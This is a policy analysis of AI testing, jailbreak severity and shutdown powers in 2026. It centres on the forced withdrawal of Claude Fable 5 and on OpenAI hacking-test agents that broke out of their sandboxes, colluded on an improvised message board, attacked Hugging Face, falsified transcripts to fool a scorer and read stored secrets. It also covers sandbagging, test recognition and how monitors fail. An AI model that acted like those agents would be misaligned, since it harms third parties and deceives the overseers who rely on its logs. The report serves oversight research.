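In 2026 the US government tried twice to strengthen AI testing without making it compulsory. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs several agencies to create a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

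Developers may ask whether a model is covered and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government may therefore see the model well before the public does. Under the order, this section cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval before release.

The order covers models based solely on their hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that was dangerous only in biology. It also doesn't specify what should happen if the government finds a serious fault during the 30 days.

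The second attempt was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Microsoft, which had signed an agreement with CAISI in May, was not among the signatories.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of checks in the two-page document. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and a separate internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

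The board committee is the most useful addition, because it gives somebody a duty to follow up on a bad result. But the committee answers to the company, and the accord creates no legal requirement. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the accord "a statement of principles" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies would police each other. The accord leaves open whether its steps will later become law.

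Rugaber and colleagues quote one engineering professor who thought the accord balanced innovation and regulation, and another who doubted that companies should be trusted so much to police themselves after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. The accord's critics have a good case on enforcement, since the companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures.

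### When nobody has to act

If CAISI finds a week before a release that a model gives reliable help with chemical weapons, it can tell the developer and other agencies, but it cannot forbid the release. The developer may fix the fault, postpone the release or go ahead, and the public may never learn what CAISI found.

The first of these is common enough that the institutes can point to problems they helped to fix. Companies also sometimes stop a release without an order. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. But this decision is easiest when a company has little to lose, and a company whose rival is about to release a similar model may judge the same fault more leniently.

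The government can also put pressure on companies. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, then released it on 9 July. Perez notes that this delay rested on voluntary agreements. In the same month, officials restricted two Anthropic models using export controls, which were made for other purposes. Even when an agreement is voluntary, a company that depends on the government for contracts and goodwill has reason to comply.

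This influence is a poor substitute for a rule because developers cannot know how serious a fault must be before officials intervene, and those who think the officials are wrong have no clear way to appeal. Officials who want a fast release can also ignore a test result that others would act on. Perez finds that American law does not say who may halt a model in use, and that state laws require reports, assessments and disclosure but give no one the power to stop a model.

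### Models that recognise a test

Even if someone had to act on every bad result, a model might behave well in the test and badly afterwards. To do so, it would need some sign that it was being tested, and such signs are hard to remove. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform and took steps to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

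AISI noted in its trends report that models can sometimes tell a test from real use. They may still behave the same way in both, since a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. It also matters how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it does so just as often as in tests, the suspicion can't help it tell the two apart, and its test behaviour may be a fair guide to how it behaves in real use. If it rarely does so, a model with bad intentions could save its bad behaviour for real use. Evaluators can't tell from test results alone which is the case.

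This makes good results harder to interpret. If a new model breaks fewer rules in a sandbox than its predecessor, it may be better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both.

Bad test results are easier to interpret than good ones. If a model misbehaves even when it suspects it is being tested, the suspicion is no reason to discount the result. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens the reassurance of a pass more than it weakens the ability of tests to find faults. A rule that lets companies release a model once it passes depends on that reassurance.

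### Models that do worse without saying so

A model could also defeat a test by deliberately hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. If it failed questions about biological weapons on purpose, testers might conclude that it needed no special safeguards. AISI found in 2025 that models could sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors, but it had not detected a model doing so without being told to.

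AISI also tested ways to catch models making deliberate errors. Some monitors read a model's answers and written reasoning, while others look for signs of deception in its internal activity. For small models, monitoring internal activity worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitoring answers and reasoning became less accurate as the tasks got harder. Both methods became less accurate when AISI gave a larger model a more complex task that involved using tools. One possible reason is that monitors can misclassify honest errors as deliberate, and models make more honest errors on hard tasks.

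These experiments show that a model could hide an ability from its testers, but not that any model has done so. The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring, because the monitors are least reliable on difficult tasks, which matter most for judging a model's most dangerous abilities.

A tester cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model could have done better. Records of the model's behavior during training would help, as would examining its internal activity, which requires more access than a customer has.

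### Evaluators inside the companies

The leading companies have begun giving some outsiders deeper access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies. According to Perez, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. The company compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

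OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This access goes well beyond a short test of a finished model. Someone who works inside a company for months can compare its public claims with its internal records and see how a model changed during training. Such access also partly addresses the problem of evaluation awareness, because records of a model's everyday work inside the company show how it behaves on real tasks.

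METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows both the value of internal data and the effect of redaction. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so the company allowed an unwelcome finding to appear. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

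That is a legitimate concern, and publishing such evidence could increase the risk. But withholding it leaves readers to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. One remedy would be to let a government body read the full version, as CAISI already can with other confidential material. The comparison with bank examiners is also limited, because an examiner works for a regulator that can penalise the bank or restrict its business, whereas METR can only publish what it finds, with whatever redactions Anthropic requires.

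## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline because red-teamers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak of the model. The government's testing agreements gave it no power to do this. The model was unavailable worldwide little more than a day after officials heard about the jailbreak, and Anthropic needed nearly three weeks to get it back online.

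### Three days on the market

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. The company considered one version, Mythos 5, better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. It went to a small group of organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, which use such models to secure their own systems. The public got Fable 5, which had classifiers to detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. A flagged request went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

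Fable's safety depended heavily on its safeguards, because the model behind them was as capable as Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable before its release. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

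Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers tested Fable in the first days after the release and got it to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon told Anthropic first. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

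### The order of 12 June

Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1pm, according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a threat to national security but giving no details. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things.

At 5:21pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10pm both models were offline. Anthropic could act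 this quickly because neither was an open-weight model.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The order allowed American citizens to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also barred foreigners inside the United States, such as a German student in Ohio. American export law treats giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that this rule, known as "deemed export", is why nationality drove the shutdown.

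Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The order took effect immediately, and the company could not verify all those users' nationalities that evening. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei called Lutnick that night and said the models would have to come down, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The government got a worldwide withdrawal without formally ordering one, and never had to justify taking the model away from Americans.

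### What the stop cost

Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Fable was only three days old, so most customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. The damage would have been much greater a year later, once businesses had built products on Fable. Even so, one customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, points out that many contracts do not cover an 18-day stop. They typically give customers credit for a short outage and may let them leave after a very long one.

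Glasswing's members lost access to Mythos 5 as well, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards. They were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers could exploit them.

Allied governments had no say in the ban. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. As written, the ban even covered the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports.

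After the withdrawal, a competing Japanese laboratory advertised its new model as free of export-control risk, and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate, according to Lawfare. This reaction matters for any international rule because, if one government can switch off a model that the rest of the world uses, other governments have a reason to prefer models that can't be switched off.

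### How dangerous the jailbreak was

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed controls only when the company refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

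Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. As Perez notes, the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders cannot check the evaluation.

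The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to an earlier Mythos model. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

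Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first bug bounties, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers got Claude Fable 5 to do ordinary defensive work on code whose flaws were already known or deliberately planted, and then needed several manual steps to turn the output into test scripts. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated,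 but Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the report.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak produced. The company had a stake in the result and chose its own outside reader, but its claim about other models is specific enough for rivals and officials to check.

The government could still have reasonably worried about what the jailbreak might produce next. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. If so, a small gap in Fable's safeguards could matter more than a large one in a weaker model's. To settle this, testers would need to try the same technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, not just show that weaker models can find easy ones. Anthropic's published comparison instead covers the flaws in Amazon's report.

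### The fix and the terms of return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. They wanted to show that the problem was already solved, but CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected the first changes, a US official told Axios.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable stayed offline. Mythos returned first despite having fewer safeguards, but the government knew exactly who would be using it.

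For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic says that it succeeds in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only this technique, so it is weak evidence of how Fable would fare against others. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for these false alarms, which makes it hard to judge whether the fix was worthwhile. Moussouris had predicted this problem, arguing that no one could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

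According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with keeping the model offline for 18 days, unless officials believed that even safeguards that strong were too weak for this model.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In his letter, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. In its own, more detailed list, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to help develop a voluntary industry standard.

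Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic had voluntarily let the government test its models for nearly two years, and it now had reason to fear losing a product if it stopped. Its competitors had made no such promises to Lutnick.

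Perez sees one useful precedent in how access to the models was restored, which happened in stages and depended on evidence. Existing rules on stopping AI barely cover restoring access. But officials worked out the stages and the evidence required as they went along.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these powers against all foreigners worldwide.

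It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A person using Fable sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export control bureau had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the bureau lacks it now.

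The department could argue that access amounts to a transfer because a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that a dangerous answer itself counts as controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole rather than any particular type of answer.

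Legion LegalTech raised some of these questions in its lawsuit, but the department lifted the controls a week after the filing. Trump's executive order of 2 June offered no alternative, since it set up only voluntary testing.

The procedure, like the law, was minimal. Kessler told the committee that no other departments had formally reviewed the decision and that this kind of letter did not require it. Such a letter takes effect immediately, which would be valuable in a real emergency, but nobody independent had to check the evidence before the stop or in the days after it.

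### What finding should justify withdrawal

If any jailbreak justified withdrawal, hardly any models would be left on the market, because by the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system whose safeguards it had tested. Anthropic made much the same objection in June, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a clear and fair legal process. Regulators therefore need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from minor ones.

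After the withdrawal, Anthropic drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors add up a jailbreak's scores on four measures, including how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, to get a provisional level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for example if there is no quick fix or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it worse, but they cannot lower it.

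If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, its level is 0 and the other three scores are not needed. By Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's finding would be level 0. Officials who thought the technique could unlock more of Mythos's abilities would score it higher. Using the scale would not have ended the June dispute, but both sides would have known which experiment to run.

It also leaves open the most important decision, which is when to take a model offline. Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary protections in place for the worst jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, but it does not name a severity level at which it would withdraw the model. A company has an obvious reason to avoid naming that threshold, so a regulator would have to set it.

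*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, would have the government assess jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models. They would also check whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long task by an agent, which Anthropic's scale does not score separately. Depending on the risk, the government could ask for a fix, limit access to users who had proved their identity or, in the most serious cases, cut off public access.

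These proposals suggest a reasonable test. Withdrawal is justified when a jailbreak gives people a seriously harmful ability they could not easily get elsewhere, others are likely to obtain the jailbreak, and no narrower measure would work in time. A universal jailbreak that gave reliable help with a new pathogen could well meet all three conditions.

On the public evidence, the Fable jailbreak did not meet the first condition and probably did not meet the third. Anthropic was already sending most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. It could have done the same with far more programming requests while it trained the new classifier. This would have annoyed many programmers, but everyone else could have kept using the model.

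Under the first condition, no model would qualify for withdrawal if several companies sold equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards. A jailbreak of any one model would add nothing to what attackers could get from the others, so each company could use its rivals' weak safeguards as a defence. A regulator would have to be able to act against all of them at once.

Officials will also rarely have good evidence in the first few hours. A rule could allow a halt of a few days on a credible report, require much stronger evidence to extend it, and include an appeal procedure like the one since proposed in Congress. Under such a rule, the government could still have stopped Fable on 12 June. To keep Fable offline the following week, the government would have had to show an independent reviewer what the jailbroken model could do that GPT-5.5 could not.

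## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours of receiving the government's letter. A month later, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI could have halted the agents at any time, but it did not know about the attack. Hugging Face removed them, and OpenAI learned a week later that they were its own.

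Two reports published on 26 August give the fullest accounts. OpenAI wrote one. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, wrote the other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### A hacking test with the safeguards off

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, as developers often do for government testers. The agents worked in sandboxes that OpenAI intended to isolate them from one another and from the open internet.

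Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The research model did most of the damage. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

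OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them improvised a message board inside a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. METR found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because it would help the others. One agent, which a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quoted on the forum LessWrong, called the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

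### What the agents were after

Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. METR studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

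Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its string and reject any that had cheated. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show them how to get past this check.

Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face to get around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built. They could have passed by submitting the strings they already had.

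METR's explanation is better supported because it rests on what the agents wrote as they worked. However, METR relied on AI to read most of the material and warns that the AI readers were often unreliable. If the agents had only wanted solutions, testers could prevent a repeat by keeping solutions off the internet, but that would not stop agents that are looking for any information about how a test is scored.

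The agents also tampered with the records of their own work. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small-scale and apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The disagreement matters because anyone deciding whether to stop a group of agents has to rely on such records.

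### How the attack ended

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were communicating and moving through the internal network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

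On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July the agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication.

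The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they gained administrator access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

By then the attack was already fading. A large share of the agents, including every main coordinator that METR identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face's records show a similar decline, from 7,677 actions on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face deserves credit for ending the intrusion, but doing so might have been harder if the coordinators had kept running.

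Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. The company had informed the police. It did not know which model was responsible, but thought the attacker might have jailbroken a commercial model or used an open-weight one. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

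OpenAI's own alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when agents were already attacking the company's internal systems. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the break-in. This was how OpenAI discovered its part in the attack, as Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). It was seven days after Hugging Face cut the agents off and 23 days after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July and called it "unprecedented", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*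 (2026).

### A kill switch in the wrong hands

On 13 July Hugging Face knew about the attack but not whose agents were behind it, while OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not that they had attacked anyone. A law letting the government order a shutdown would not have helped that week, because officials would not have known where to send the order. The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would face the same difficulty.

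Hugging Face's investigation found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and an outside account that the agents had used. If victims had been able to send such evidence to a common contact point, and developers had been required to check it against their logs, the two companies might have linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents sooner. Regulators could also require developers to search their systems whenever a victim reports an attack by agents of unknown origin.

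A lower threshold for stopping would have helped even more. The responders on 27 June had evidence that agents were doing things the test was supposed to prevent, though they had no evidence of harm to another company. Pausing an internal test loses some computing time and delays some research, but it doesn't cut off customers as the withdrawal of Fable 5 did, so a company can reasonably do it on much weaker evidence.

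Finding every copy of the research model also took time. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything using that family of models, and two days later the company stopped all training and inference related to the main model. On 29 July, ten days after the alarm, it shut down another version that was still running with little traffic on systems OpenAI controlled.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and did in hours what it said would usually take days. It did not take this as an argument against safeguards, but the incident does suggest that defenders need approved access to capable models before an emergency, especially if governments restrict open-weight ones.

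### Six places to stop an agent

An agent's model and the program that drives it often run on different companies' machines, as with the wholesaler's payment agent. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt such a system, none of them sufficient alone.

| Where to halt it | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
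| The agent's tools | The company using the agent | The program, which may try again or find another tool |
| The program's server | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider | The model, and any copy of the program started elsewhere |
| The model's servers | The model's developer | The program, including actions already under way |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover buying them and not running them |
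| The power supply | The electricity company or data centre | Anything running elsewhere |

The July incident shows how halting agents in one place can fail. On 5 July OpenAI shut down the compromised service, but within three days the agents had found another way out through its replacement. They also worked from machines outside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal and into a user's account at another service. The agents had also left software on Hugging Face's servers, which only Hugging Face could remove.

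Perez notes that the incident revealed a seventh place, the channel the agents used to communicate. On 20 July OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. Without the channel, each agent would have had to rediscover what the others had learned.

This case was also unusually simple because OpenAI had built the models, was running the agents and controlled the servers they were supposed to stay on. With a commercial agent, several companies in different countries may share that control. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none in force that covers the program's server, the chips or the power supply, and none that provides for a halt at several places at once.

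Some researchers propose chips that would run only while someone kept renewing their authorisation. If nobody renewed it, the system would stop, even if the developer did not know its agents were loose. In early July, however, OpenAI would probably have renewed the authorisation, since it had just decided that testing could resume. An outside authority might have refused if it had known about the earlier alerts.

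Cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need. It also doesn't undo what an agent has already done elsewhere, such as sending messages, making payments or altering records. The payments and altered records stay in place until someone reverses them.

In July the agents copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and placed some private data in public ones. Hugging Face had to replace credentials and rebuild machines afterward.

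Agents can also leave behind material that other agents can use. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier attacks and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when an improvised message board was available, and found that the training had rewarded some unauthorised collaboration. Ending a test does not remove what a model has learned, so OpenAI also had to restrict access to the model weights.

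### Other tests that reached real targets

Anthropic also lost control of tests in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September it disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

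CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Government testers can make the same kind of mistake, as the UK AI Security Institute did when its agents acted against real people and organisations during an evaluation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, though not all were break-ins.

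In Anthropic's four cases, the test environment already had a route to the internet, and testers could have found and closed it by carefully checking the connections beforehand. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke through the barriers around them, and did so again after a repair, so checking the set-up once would not have been enough. In both kinds of failure, a model that was supposed to be in a simulation or a sandbox attacked a real organisation.

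### Containing dangerous tests

Testing a model for dangerous abilities requires conditions that make it more dangerous. Testers remove safeguards, give the model hard problems and let it work for a long time. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason.

OpenAI stresses that its products run under different conditions. In early experiments after the incident, the standing instructions and software used in those products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. This is reassuring for customers, but it also means that the agents that most need containment are those in the company's own tests.

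A law that requires red-teaming should therefore specify how developers must contain the tests. Sandboxes need several independent barriers, and testers should assume that agents will attack any shared service they can reach. Before a test starts, someone should check that its tasks are solvable, or at least limit how long agents can work on tasks that no model has solved. If there is evidence that agents have broken their isolation, the test should pause until someone can explain that evidence.

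The rules also need to cover models the public never sees. A duty to test models before release would not have applied to OpenAI's research model, because the company had no plans to release it.

Strict containment can make a test less realistic, and small testing organisations may struggle to afford it. If a law makes testing too difficult, developers may know less about the models they release. A sensible rule would require the strongest containment only when testers run a capable model without its usual safeguards.

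### OpenAI's changes and California's lawsuit

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner. It has since restricted its research systems' access to the internet and put two separate layers of network controls around high-risk tests. It is also extending automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every model that can use tools. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

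That may be true, but the alert of 27 June also reached people, and they let the test continue. The more important change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe warning is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI is also building a tool to halt tests company-wide, and working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the alarm.

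In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's highest category of hacking risk. According to Perez, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stronger security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

These are still a company's promises about its own conduct, and outsiders have examined only part of what went wrong. The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI and saw far more material than outside investigators usually get. But they agreed to study only the agents' behaviour up to 13 July, not the company's safeguards or response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called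 for investigators to have the same access and independence as American transport accident investigators, required by law if companies will not offer it.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The alert of 27 June and the crash a week later will make that explanation harder to defend, although neither showed that the agents would attack another company. If the case reaches the stage where the state can demand internal records, it may also reveal why the staff on call let the test continue. That question was outside the agreed scope of METR's investigation.

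## Shutdown experiments and the record of AI incidents

OpenAI's agents carried on with the break-in at Hugging Face mainly because nobody had ordered them to stop, so the incident provides little evidence about whether agents obey such an order. Researchers have tested this in the laboratory, and Perez has studied how often anyone stops harmful AI systems outside the laboratory.

### Why a system might resist shutdown

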